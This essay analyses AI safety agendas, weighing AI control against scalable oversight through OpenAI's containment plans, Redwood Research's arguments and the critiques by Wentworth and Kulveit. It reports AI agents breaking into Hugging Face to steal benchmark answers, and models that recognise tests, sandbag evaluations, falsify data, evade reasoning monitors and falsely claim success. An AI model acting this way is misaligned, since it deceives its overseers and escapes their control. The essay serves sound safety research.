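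There has been only one funding round, which isn't enough to show whether the UK AI Security Institute's priorities are moving in either direction. Applications are closed, and the institute considers a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Projects from the first round may run for some time, so research can continue to grow for a while after the funding decisions have stopped.

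### Containment and safety cases at OpenAI

In September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI returned to the question of how to justify training a powerful model. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed, which makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

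The idea behind the 2026 proposal has a precedent in OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment plan. OpenAI wrote that solving alignment would include giving evidence and arguments that convince machine learning and safety researchers that the problem is solved. Under the 2026 proposal, a developer would only have to show that a particular training run is safe enough to continue, and could do so partly by showing that the model is well contained.

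The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts of OpenAI's plan: alignment training, containment and monitoring. Containment means strengthening sandboxes and repeatedly trying to break out of them to find gaps that developers can close. Monitoring means watching for misaligned actions as they happen, alerting a person on call and automatically pausing the affected run. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of what agents did. Containment and monitoring are largely control measures, though some would also be sensible precautions against accidents.

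Alignment training is OpenAI's first line of defence, and it overlaps only partly with scalable oversight. The company wants developers to avoid rewarding models that cheat, to clean up training data using AI agents and manual review, and to adjust automated graders to penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. These measures improve the feedback a model receives, but developers would still need scalable oversight to catch cheating that is too subtle for the graders and the people who review the data.

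One of the guidelines involves a trade-off between control and scalable oversight. Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and monitors can read it for signs of misbehaviour. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants to keep this reasoning hidden from automated graders, since a model rewarded partly for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that gets past the monitors. Graders would often judge the work better if they could read the reasoning, so OpenAI is giving up some quality of feedback to keep the monitoring useful.

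The September guidelines cover only training with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, also covers deployment and describes how the emphasis changes between the two stages. During training, when the company knows least about a model's alignment, it depends more on sandboxes and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape so that it can find weak points. As a model gains access to more of the world, alignment and controls on the surrounding system become more important.

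Alignment matters more than the emphasis on sandboxes suggests, because a model that must stay in a sandbox is of limited use, and a company can sell it only after letting it out. OpenAI says that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra when the model needed more time to meet the company's standards. It also concluded from the Hugging Face attack that sandboxes alone are not enough for highly capable models, and now monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. These are OpenAI's own accounts, so they are better evidence of its priorities than of how well its safeguards work.

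OpenAI's documents of 2023 and 2026 deal with different systems, so they do not necessarily show a change of mind from trusting scalable oversight to trusting containment. The Superalignment plan of 2023 was for AI much smarter than people, which OpenAI thought might arrive within the decade. The 2026 documents are about models that the company is already training and selling. OpenAI could consistently hold that today's models need sandboxes and that superintelligence will need scalable oversight. Its arrangements for the later problem did change, however. In 2023 it had a named team, a deadline and a stated amount of computing power, but the team was gone within a year.

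### Did scalable oversight shrink?

A field can lose most of its share while it grows. Suppose that 40 people worked on AI safety in 2023, 20 of them on scalable oversight and 2 on control, and that three years later there were 160, with 30 on scalable oversight and 40 on control. Scalable oversight's share would have fallen from 50 per cent to about 19 per cent, although half as many people again were working on it. (All of these numbers are invented.)

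The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team is the clearest case of scalable oversight shrinking. Scalable oversight lost a claim on a large block of computing power and a place near the top of the company's priorities. Some of the team continued the work elsewhere, so the field probably lost less than OpenAI did. How much less depends on how many of them stayed with the subject and how much of the promised computing power the team ever received.

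Research on scalable oversight continued elsewhere. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both had teams working on it in 2025, and Arb Research lists new work from that year on a debate protocol, on combining debate with weak-to-strong generalization, and on whether AI debate helps people assess controversial claims. At least some of the Alignment Project's money probably went to scalable oversight too, since the institute names it among the problems it most wants solved.

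Publication counts are not much better at showing which agenda gets more attention. Arb Research's review lists 22 outputs under control and 12 under a heading for using existing models to improve and align later ones, which includes much of the work on debate. But the review also has separate headings for debate and for monitoring a model's reasoning, and some items could fit under several headings. Moving a few papers between headings could make either agenda look larger.

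Scalable oversight probably became a smaller share of safety research without itself shrinking. Control grew mainly through new teams and newcomers, and the people Anthropic moved in 2026 came mostly from product and model development. Arb Research estimated in 2025 that safety staff made up less than 5 per cent of the workforce at each of the five large companies it compared, so a company could expand its control work several times over without taking anyone from scalable oversight. This conclusion is tentative because the companies announce staff moves under headings such as "alignment" and "security", which are too broad to distinguish the two agendas. Yearly counts of the researchers and computing power devoted to each agenda since 2023 could easily overturn it.

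A company can hire more researchers, but its leaders' attention is limited. In the second half of 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had to explain why their models had broken into other people's computers, and they responded largely with sandboxes, monitoring, restricted access and delays. An executive can announce a stronger sandbox within weeks of an incident, but nobody can promise that quickly that people will be able to judge a superhuman research plan. Scalable oversight therefore probably lost attention to control in those discussions, even where its teams were growing.

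## The argument that control is more tractable in the near term

Control spread after 2023 partly because its advocates could describe work that a developer could start at once. In January 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research claimed that control was much more tractable than alignment for reducing the risk from scheming models over the next eight years, meaning that each unit of further work on control would reduce that risk by more. Their claim doesn't cover later systems or failures without scheming, which John Wentworth, a critic of control research, thinks pose most of the danger.

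The argument rests on five premises:

1. Current methods cannot rule out scheming in a capable model.
2. It is easier to test what a model can do than what it wants.
3. AI will become transformatively useful before it becomes uncontrollable.
4. Controlling such systems requires no basic breakthrough.
5. Catching a model in the act changes what developers do.

If all five premises hold, a developer can get useful work out of dangerous systems for long enough to prepare for later ones, without ever learning what goals those systems have. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports some of them much better than others.

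### Ruling out scheming

In 2024 the only way Redwood knew to rule out scheming with confidence was to show that a model was incapable of it. Shlegeris thought GPT-4 met this standard, and told AXRP that its answers about how it would seize power were not very smart. Good behaviour is weak evidence that a more capable model is not scheming, and training away bad behaviour may not help either. Greenblatt said in the same interview that a model trained out of an egregious act might have become aligned or only better at hiding. A schemer could also mislead researchers who study honesty training by acting as though the training had worked.

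A critic can reply that developers usually only need to know whether the chance of scheming is small enough, and that several kinds of imperfect evidence might together show that it is. For example, OpenAI took 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks and simulated how GPT-6 Astra would have handled them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 cases, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the flags concerned a broader misaligned plan.

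The value of such evidence depends on whether a schemer would have noticed the test. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is a schemer, and gives it a test that every honest model passes. If a schemer would fail half the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 5 per cent. If a schemer recognises most tests and would fail one time in ten, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9 per cent.

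Models now recognise tests more often. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of cases, against 2.8 per cent for Sol. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found such awareness in 41 per cent of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 51 per cent at the highest. In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17 per cent) and Sol in 36 of 100 (36 per cent). Apollo does not consider the low rates of misbehaviour it saw substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model recognised so many tests and the testing period was so short.

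Test recognition probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. (OpenAI could only leave out the cases in which a model wrote its suspicion down.)

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment. When the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected its behavior. A model that attacks only targets it correctly believes to be fake is less dangerous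 than these results suggest.

Developers therefore still cannot rule out scheming in a model like Astra, but that doesn't make scheming likely. In *Buck Shlegeris on controlling AI that wants to take over*, an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2025, Shlegeris imagines having put the chance of misalignment at 30 per cent before a model first tried to escape. Wiblin mentions sceptics who would have said one in a thousand. If the sceptics are right, control protects against a very small risk, and the same effort might do more good correcting ordinary errors.

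### Testing what a model can do

A control evaluation is reliable only if the red team is at least as good at finding attacks as the model would be. Redwood expected people to meet this condition with early transformative AI because they have more time to think than the model, know more about the safeguards, and can learn from a failed attempt and try again, while a model that fails may be caught.

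Even if a control evaluation indicates less than a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe from scheming models, Redwood thinks the true chance is "probably more like 5% to 20%", because the evaluation itself may be flawed.

An invented example shows what this implies for spending. Suppose an evaluation has a 15 per cent chance of being badly wrong, in which case a scheming model would succeed 60 per cent of the time. If the evaluation is sound, the risk is the measured 1 per cent. The overall risk is then about 10 per cent, nearly all of it from the possibility of a bad evaluation. Better safeguards that cut the measured risk to 0.1 per cent would reduce the overall risk only to about 9 per cent, while halving the chance of a bad evaluation would reduce it to about 5 per cent. Once the measured risk is low, a developer gains much more by improving its evaluations than by improving its safeguards.

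Test recognition is also a problem for control evaluations, because a model that recognises an evaluation can hide its abilities as well as its motives. Hiding abilities should be harder, since a red team can train a model to succeed at an attack and measure how well it does, whereas developers have no comparable way to make a model reveal its motives. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was able to underperform deliberately in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI had been pushing the model to evade its monitors, so the result concerns Astra's ability rather than its inclination. The result still matters for control evaluations because they assume the inclination.

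The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 provides some evidence about the red team's other advantages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents knew less about their evaluation than its designers did. They believed the automated scorer would check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way, and they worked hard to get past this check, which did not exist. This fits Redwood's expectation that models will be poorly informed about the measures they face.

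The agents did get practice, however, by sharing what they learned. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks so that the others could benefit from the results. Redwood had expected that a model might be unable to learn from its failures because it could carry little information between runs. If a large group of agents can communicate, each can learn from failures that ended another agent's run, and the red team has to be better than the whole group.

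### Readable reasoning

Redwood's confidence that people could out-plan a model depended largely on how models worked in 2024. Models could then do hard tasks only by writing out their reasoning step by step, so a monitor that read it would have a good chance of noticing an elaborate plot. Redwood warned that this might change, and listed long chains of unreadable reasoning as one of the main reasons early transformative AI could be uncontrollable. In mid-2025 several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper describing readable reasoning as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* (2026).

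OpenAI then reported that Astra was substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors. Its written reasoning is less likely to contain evidence of misbehaviour, and it can do much more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK institute suggesting that the length of task Astra can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026) quotes the system card's finding that monitoring is significantly worse for Astra than for Sol, even when the monitor sees the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

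Astra also has more control over what it writes. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Astra scored 60.9 per cent on OpenAI's measure of this, and Sol scored 16.1 per cent. OpenAI considers such control undesirable because it makes the model's reasoning less trustworthy as evidence. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, so the model can probably evade monitors only on tasks that need little reasoning.

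It is uncertain why Astra has more control over its written reasoning. Forkast links the change to Astra's reported architecture. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes the likely design as a looped transformer, a network that can apply the same computation to an input several times before it produces the next piece of text. More loops allow more reasoning that nobody can read. OpenAI, however, is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the increase in control. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts who worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending its design. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to estimate how much unwritten reasoning a design allows, to support a proposal that developers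 disclose that amount.

The UK institute had predicted a decline of this kind a few months before Astra's release. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature and interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities. They use "oversight" to mean detecting bad behaviour by auditing models, monitoring them and investigating incidents, which is less ambitious than scalable oversight's aim of training superhuman systems. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse, and concluded that it depends on properties of current models that are likely to erode unless developers intervene.

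UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) reports that existing techniques still mostly work well, but that newer ones are not mature enough to replace them. The experts disagreed about whether monitoring a model's actions, together with control measures, would be enough to prevent harm. These are judgements rather than measurements. They matter for Redwood's argument because, as Taylor explains, the ratings of likelihood and severity apply to the period before AI fully automates AI research, which includes much of the time when Redwood needs control to work.

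If models' reasoning stops being readable, control may remain fairly strong against the theft of a model's weights but become weaker against research sabotage. OpenAI expects that a monitor could recognise many highly destructive actions without seeing the reasoning behind them. Research sabotage is harder to spot that way because it can pass for carelessness. This would be a problem for a plan that relies on AI systems to do safety research. Greenblatt told AXRP in 2024 that he was not sure that preventing sabotage was easier than stopping a model from stealing its weights or hacking its data centre.

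Alignment tests also become less reliable when a model's reasoning is harder to read, probably more so than control evaluations, so the comparison in Redwood's second premise still looks right. But a developer deciding whether to run a dangerous model needs an evaluation it can rely on, not just one that is better than an alignment test. The 5 to 20 per cent that Redwood suggested in 2024 may also be too low for models that can plan without writing the plan down.

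### Useful before uncontrollable

Redwood calls a model uncontrollable when it is so good at evading safeguards, or at sabotaging evaluations of them, that controlling it is no longer feasible. A model that far surpassed people in every field would probably be uncontrollable, but Redwood expects weaker models to become transformatively useful first. A model that far surpassed people only in hacking, persuasion or manipulating scientific results could cause trouble sooner. Redwood considers this unlikely because such skills tend to improve along with general ability, unless developers train models on them much more than on other work.

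Hacking may be the exception. Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. No comparable evidence shows that any model speeds up research thirtyfold, Redwood's rough threshold for transformative usefulness. Still, skill at hacking does not make a model uncontrollable in Redwood's sense. OpenAI does not claim that Astra's attacks would baffle a team of people with months to study them.

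Redwood also thought that a careful developer could make it very hard for models to coordinate, even copies of the same model. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence against this. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent sending out hundreds of assignments, and others recruiting volunteers or agreeing on rules for sharing their tools, though the agents also had conflicts and did not always coordinate well. The incident is not a fair test of Redwood's claim, because OpenAI had not set up the kind of control protocol Redwood recommends, and has since added stricter safeguards. But it does show that agents will coordinate at scale once they can communicate, so a developer that relies on keeping them apart has to do so thoroughly.

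Even if AI becomes useful before it becomes uncontrollable, the time between may be too short to finish the safety research. The 30 years of research Redwood describes would take 15 months at 30 times the speed, including three months of setup. Redwood estimates that if companies build as fast as they can, uncontrollable AI may follow useful, controllable AI by six months to a year. On these figures, developers would have to slow down by three to nine months to finish the research. They could shorten that delay by preparing safeguards in advance.

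The estimate also assumes that AI speeds up all the research equally. Suppose a tenth of it cannot go faster, perhaps because some experiments take a fixed amount of time. That tenth would take three years. The remaining 27 years of work would take about eleven months at 30 times the speed, and with three months of setup the total would be just over four years. A bottleneck this modest could matter more than whether the speed-up is thirtyfold or a hundredfold.

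Redwood hopes that developers will delay building uncontrollable AI for several years. It expects the leading companies to have one to three years before slower rivals create serious risks of their own, and thinks AI could help governments enforce a longer delay. The premise therefore depends on politics and on competition between companies, as well as on the order in which abilities appear. Control researchers can give companies a clearer point at which to stop by designing good evaluations, but they cannot make companies stop.

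### Working without a breakthrough

Redwood restricted its proposal to techniques that were ready to use. In 2024 it knew of no research direction that was overwhelmingly likely to make control obsolete, and thought it plausible that such research would not succeed even within ten years. It compared the task to protecting Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that holds enormous sums even though many people want to steal them. Coinbase has no perfect defence, so its engineers keep looking for weaknesses and fixing them. Redwood expected developers to improve control in much the same way, by repeatedly testing their safeguards against red teams.

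Shlegeris put it more strongly in *Buck Shlegeris on controlling AI that wants to take over*, saying that a list of about 40 things, none of which seemed very hard, would probably remove much of the problem. Some developers have since done a few things of this sort. For example, OpenAI has extended its internal monitoring of tool use to Astra's customers, which uses significant computing power but did not require new science.

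Human review is a weak point in the argument that control needs no breakthrough. In Redwood's first control experiments, a trusted model chose a small share of code for people to check. The researchers assumed that people could reliably tell whether this code was dangerous, which Redwood acknowledged was a simplification. Skilled programmers can probably do this for short programs. For a long research project or code that no one can follow, reviewers would need better scalable oversight methods, which may well require a breakthrough. Keeping the strongest models away from such work would avoid that need but make the models less useful.

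Monitoring a model's reasoning was also ready to use in 2024, but it may not remain so. *Astra Is Hard To Monitor*, a commentary on the system card, predicts that within a year this monitoring will very probably be unable to serve its present purpose. OpenAI is investigating alternatives, including monitors that use the activity inside a model's network, but says there is "real uncertainty" about whether its efforts will succeed. If readable reasoning disappears, developers will still have simpler measures, such as restricting access and monitoring actions, but they might need new science to achieve the level of control that Redwood thought possible without any.

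Companies may also fail to adopt measures they already know how to use. According to the introduction to his interview, Shlegeris did not think the world was on track to do his 40 things. Redwood guessed that once AI had doubled a company's speed, maintaining control would take about 10 per cent of its resources, which is a lot to ask of a company in a race. If a measure is simple but executives will not pay for it, another researcher can help by making it cheaper or showing that it works, but the obstacle may not be technical.

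### What developers do after a catch

Redwood counts catching a model as a success, but this makes sense only if the developer responds. Suppose safeguards catch 90 per cent of a model's attempts to cause a catastrophe. If the developer stops using the model after the first catch, the chance of a catastrophe is 10 per cent. If the developer changes nothing and the model tries ten times, the chance is about 65 per cent. If the developer learns enough from each catch to halve the chance of missing the next attempt, the chance of a catastrophe over ten attempts is about 19 per cent.

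Shlegeris thinks that a company could be right to keep using a model it has caught trying to escape. In the 2025 interview he suggests that the company might reasonably feel safer the day after catching the attempt than the day before, because it knows that the attempt failed, can study how close the model came, and can use the example to improve its detectors. He also expects many sceptics to explain the attempt away with remarks such as "AIs do weird stuff sometimes". Even someone who put the chance of misalignment at 30 per cent would only raise it by a factor of about three. Greenblatt hoped in 2024 that a catch would lead people to work out what had gone wrong before they resumed building powerful AI, but he told AXRP that this might be too optimistic.

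The incidents of 2026, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems without permission, are an imperfect test of these expectations because nobody caught a schemer. According to an early account in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026), OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to a benchmark. Wijk and colleagues report that many of the agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, which fits METR's judgement that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. The agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but they joined it because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

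People who worry about scheming can point out that hundreds of agents knowingly did something forbidden, while people who don't can point out that the agents were trying to get a good score. METR wants independent researchers to look into the causes of the most serious incidents, partly to settle such questions about motive. The Decoder reports that it has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. Greenblatt helped write both the 2024 argument and the investigation. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI. The company could redact confidential material, but the investigators say that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions was removed.

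OpenAI extended its monitoring, introduced stricter controls on training and evaluation, and required models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them widely. It also paused work that did not meet the new rules until the work complied. On 3 September, less than eight weeks after the attack, it released Astra, its most capable model so far, which it admitted was harder to monitor. The delays to GPT-6.1 Astra and to Anthropic's next model came later.

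These delays were costly, so catching misbehaviour clearly had an effect. But the companies treated the problem as something to fix before continuing, rather than as a reason to stop until they understood their models' goals. That is closer to the third case in the calculation, where the developer keeps going and learns from each catch, than to the first. Developers might react more strongly if they caught a model carrying out a long-term plan to gain power. But the evidence of such a plan would probably be disputed, and a company under pressure to release its next model would have a reason to prefer a milder explanation.

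OpenAI justified releasing Astra partly by saying it was better aligned. After the Hugging Face attack, the company built a test in which a model working on extremely hard hacking tasks could cheat by attacking a system outside its assignment. Sol seriously attempted this 55.4 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it did not create training exercises to target this test, so Astra may have learned a general lesson about staying within its assignment. But Astra's reasoning during the test often dealt with whether the task was meant to be impossible, and Greenblatt's warning about models that learn to hide still applies. To decide between these explanations, OpenAI would have to know Astra's goals, which control was supposed to make unnecessary. Redwood advises developers to keep every model that might be capable of scheming under control until they have an "extremely solid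 argument" that it is aligned, however well it behaves after a fix.

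## The objection that control leaves the harder problem unsolved

A developer could keep every suspect model under control for years and still not learn how to align anything more powerful. John Wentworth thinks something like this is likely. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), he argues that control would not help much even if it worked, without claiming that it is impossible.

### Wentworth's argument

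Wentworth starts from a deliberately oversimplified model with two stages: early transformative AI, which is roughly as capable as people, and superintelligence. A superintelligence would probably kill or permanently disempower everyone unless somebody had first solved some hard technical problems in alignment, and he believes nobody currently knows how to solve them. Control's advocates hope that the early systems will solve these problems.

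Shlegeris had defended the focus on scheming as the main plausible way the first very dangerous or very useful AIs could cause a catastrophe. Wentworth doesn't think most of the danger comes from those AIs. He hears many researchers put the chance of a successful scheme by early AI at 2 to 20 per cent, and he finds that range sensible. But stronger systems will follow, so he thinks the main question about the early ones is whether they really solve the problem the stronger ones pose.

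The disaster he considers most typical involves no scheming. A company builds an early transformative AI, and its alignment team asks it how to align superintelligence. The AI produces slop, a proposal that seems plausible but is wrong. The team can't test the proposal on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, and it has experience only with much weaker systems, so it can judge the proposal by little except whether the argument sounds right. The argument does sound right, so the company adopts the proposal, lets its AI improve itself, and discovers the mistake too late or never.

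Wentworth illustrates slop with AI-generated pictures of "baby peacocks", tiny birds with fanned-out tails. Real chicks look nothing like this, but a person who has never seen one has no obvious reason to doubt the pictures. Someone has to look at a real chick to find the error, but the company will have to decide whether its solution works before anyone can look at a real superintelligence.

The team could ask the AI to criticise its own proposal, but arguments that satisfy a particular group of researchers are easier to find than a solution, so the second answer may be slop too. A flattering model may tell the researchers that their favourite ideas will work. Even if someone examines the AI with good tools and correctly concludes that it is not scheming, the proposal could still be wrong.

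For the same reason, perfect control would not prevent this disaster. Even if the safeguards stopped every escape and every deliberate error, the monitors would not flag the mistaken proposal, because the AI did not intend the mistake. The proposal would reach the team unchanged, and the company would enter the second stage with a method that doesn't work.

Wentworth doubts that control research will teach lessons that apply to superintelligence, and says that control researchers mostly don't expect it to either. He imagines developers scaling up written reasoning until one model's transcript resembles the records of a whole society. People could read only a tiny part of it, and would lack the context to understand what they read. Some part of the transcript would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole were well aligned. The words might also have little to do with the system's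 effects, much as a charity can write many memos about poverty without reducing it.

Adding more stages to the model doesn't remove the problem, because each generation of AI then has to align the next. If each of five handovers had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, the whole chain would have about a 59 per cent chance. Smaller steps might be easier to get right, though, so more stages don't necessarily mean more risk.

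Some of the failures on Wentworth's list have little to do with slop. The company might never ask its alignment team for help, might want the team only for appearances, or might simplify a good solution until it no longer works. When a reader objected that no technical research could fix such failures of leadership, Wentworth replied that organisations find it much easier to use knowledge correctly in a well-understood field, such as electrical engineering. That may be true in the long run, but these failures count against scalable oversight about as much as against control, because better judgements about research don't help if the company won't act on them.

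### Why reviewers might miss the errors

Wentworth says little about why competent researchers would fail to notice that the work is wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) explains this more fully, assuming that the AI agents doing the research are not scheming.

In one plan, a developer uses each generation of agents to help estimate the probability that the next generation is scheming, and deploys the next one if the evidence is good enough. Some of this work, such as a proof, is easy to check. But nobody can safely put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. Researchers therefore study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how much they can infer from the results about the powerful model. Experts may disagree about that, or all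 be wrong in the same direction.

People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to catch, partly because training on human approval discourages the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make errors that no reviewer would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model what the test is for. And they can produce far more work than people have time to read.

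A set of papers can lead to a wrong conclusion even if none of them contains a mistake, because they may all rely on the same false theory. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a new model is scheming, and each of ten papers halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose that all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, that the theory has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and that the papers are worthless if it is. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 5 per cent, roughly 50 times the figure for independent papers.

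In most sciences, later experiments correct errors of this kind, but in alignment the correction might come only after a company has deployed a misaligned model.

There is some evidence that current models produce slop when the work is hard to check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes AIs that oversell their work, play down problems, and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on tasks that are larger or that a program can't easily check. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. Wentworth's argument depends on errors that people can't catch, though, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can still catch many of these models' errors fairly easily.

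### Replies from control's advocates

Shlegeris called the essay a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but he was not convinced that control should therefore get less than, say, 20 per cent of all safety research effort. He thought that stopping early AI from escaping or massively sabotaging research was good on almost any view of what comes later, and that sceptics had to show why people could ignore those dangers.

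This reply disputes the last step of Wentworth's argument. Even if most of the risk comes from superintelligence, work on a smaller risk can still be valuable if it is effective. One reader who put numbers into the two-stage model concluded that both problems deserved billions of dollars. Shlegeris's estimate of 20 per cent is an intuition. He admitted that he had never justified it in detail, because that would require forecasting how powerful AI will develop. Wentworth gave no estimate of his own.

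Greenblatt questions whether people need to solve the alignment of superintelligence. He would rather aim for AIs that are not superintelligent but are trustworthy, wise and capable enough to take over safety work from people and deal with whatever comes next. Aligning these AIs might require new ideas, but he doesn't think people need whole new research agendas to make success much more likely.

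If Greenblatt is right, the alignment team in Wentworth's story has an easier job. It has to decide whether to trust an AI of roughly human ability, which it can study directly, rather than whether a plan for superintelligence is correct. But a trustworthy AI can still be bad at the work, and if it produces slop, it would hand the same mistaken plan to its successors. Greenblatt asks for competence at open-ended tasks as well as good intentions, so developers would need to measure competence on work that is hard to check, which is much of the problem he hoped to avoid.

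Redwood also considers some of the slop problem part of control. According to Shlegeris, getting useful research out of scheming models is a control problem, but Redwood had mostly studied sudden catastrophes because they were simpler. He hoped to do more work on the research problem. He also said that getting useful research out of models that are *not* scheming falls outside control, and that the right techniques are probably somewhat different. This concedes that control does not address the disaster Wentworth thinks most likely.

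Shlegeris and Wentworth then argued about whether simple checks could catch a lying model. Shlegeris gave the example of a question with a numerical answer that would take a person eight hours to work out. The developer could ask the model for a justification, then reword the question, ask it again, and compare the results. Shlegeris thought even a brilliant liar would struggle to give consistent explanations that led to the same wrong number both times.

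Wentworth replied that instead of choosing a number at random, a liar would make a natural mistake that the reviewers might have made themselves or repeat a wrong answer that most experts believe, and it could do either consistently. A model that had learned to please its reviewers might do the same without any plan to deceive. Greenblatt asked whether there is nearly always one mistake so natural that a model would settle on it twice, and suggested that reviewers could look for such mistakes and investigate them closely. Shlegeris expected that developers could mostly solve the problem and said he was researching it. Wentworth claimed only that solving it would take more than asking the model twice.

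### The disagreement they never argued out

About eight months after the essay appeared, Wentworth commented again to correct the impression that he had left Shlegeris's reply unanswered. He thought they had found their main disagreement but had never argued about it. Wentworth expects scheming by early transformative AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Wentworth was content not to argue the point because he didn't think every debate was worth having.

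He had sketched some reasons earlier. The AIs that matter most might arrive before there are large numbers of brilliant ones. Scheming might not arise by default, or the schemers might fail to cooperate. Scheming might remain easy to detect by reading models' written reasoning. Or the future might be too strange for current ideas about scheming to apply.

Astra's less readable reasoning and the cooperation between agents in the Hugging Face attack have since weakened two of these reasons. But nobody has yet caught a model pursuing a long-term plan for power. In the 2026 discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, one contributor agreed that current AIs are very unlikely to be scheming. This fits Wentworth's expectations, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, which is about more capable systems.

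Shlegeris also argued that slop would be much harder to deal with if the AIs were scheming. Wentworth answered that if slop and scheming both stay at about their current levels, slop will be by far the bigger obstacle to aligning superintelligence. Both claims could be true, but Wentworth's is a reason to work on slop first only if scheming doesn't grow faster than slop as models improve.

### Could control make things worse?

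Jan Kulveit goes further than Wentworth. In *AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (2025), he argues that control makes little difference if alignment is going well. If alignment is going badly, he thinks society would have stopped most of the AIs that control stops, because it is very hard for any single agent to overthrow an established government. Society would stop them after a moderate public disaster, which might push governments and companies into serious action. A takeover attempt stopped by a company's own safeguards would probably have less effect. Control could therefore replace useful warnings with ones that people ignore, and make a full takeover more likely later.

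Some invented numbers show what this depends on. Take 100 possible futures in which an early AI tries to seize power. Without control, society stops 90 of the attempts, and the shock lowers the risk of a later catastrophe from 50 per cent to 30 per cent. The result is 10 early catastrophes and 27 later ones, or 37 in total. Suppose instead that control stops 90 attempts before they do any damage, and society stops nine of the other ten, leaving one early catastrophe. If nobody outside the company takes the 90 failed attempts seriously, 45 of those futures still end in catastrophe later. So do about three of the nine in which society stopped the AI, which brings the total to about 49.

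In this example, control would do better than no control if news of the failed attempts lowered the later risk below 37 per cent, or if society were worse at stopping AIs than Kulveit thinks. So his argument is strongest for modest attempts that society could certainly handle, and weakest for the first AI that society could not handle.

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 served as warnings, and no one had to give up on control to get them. The harm got the companies' attention, as Kulveit would expect, but their first response fell well short of the change he hopes for.

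Other critics make a simpler objection, which doesn't depend on how well society would cope. Small disasters caused by limited AIs might frighten people into taking alignment seriously. If control prevents those disasters, companies may carry on until they build an AI clever enough to defeat the safeguards. Shlegeris replied that the objection applies equally to alignment research, since a weak model that behaves well doesn't cause alarming disasters either. The critic who raised the objection agreed that it applies to much current alignment work, which aims to make today's models behave, and said he was conflicted about control rather than opposed to it.

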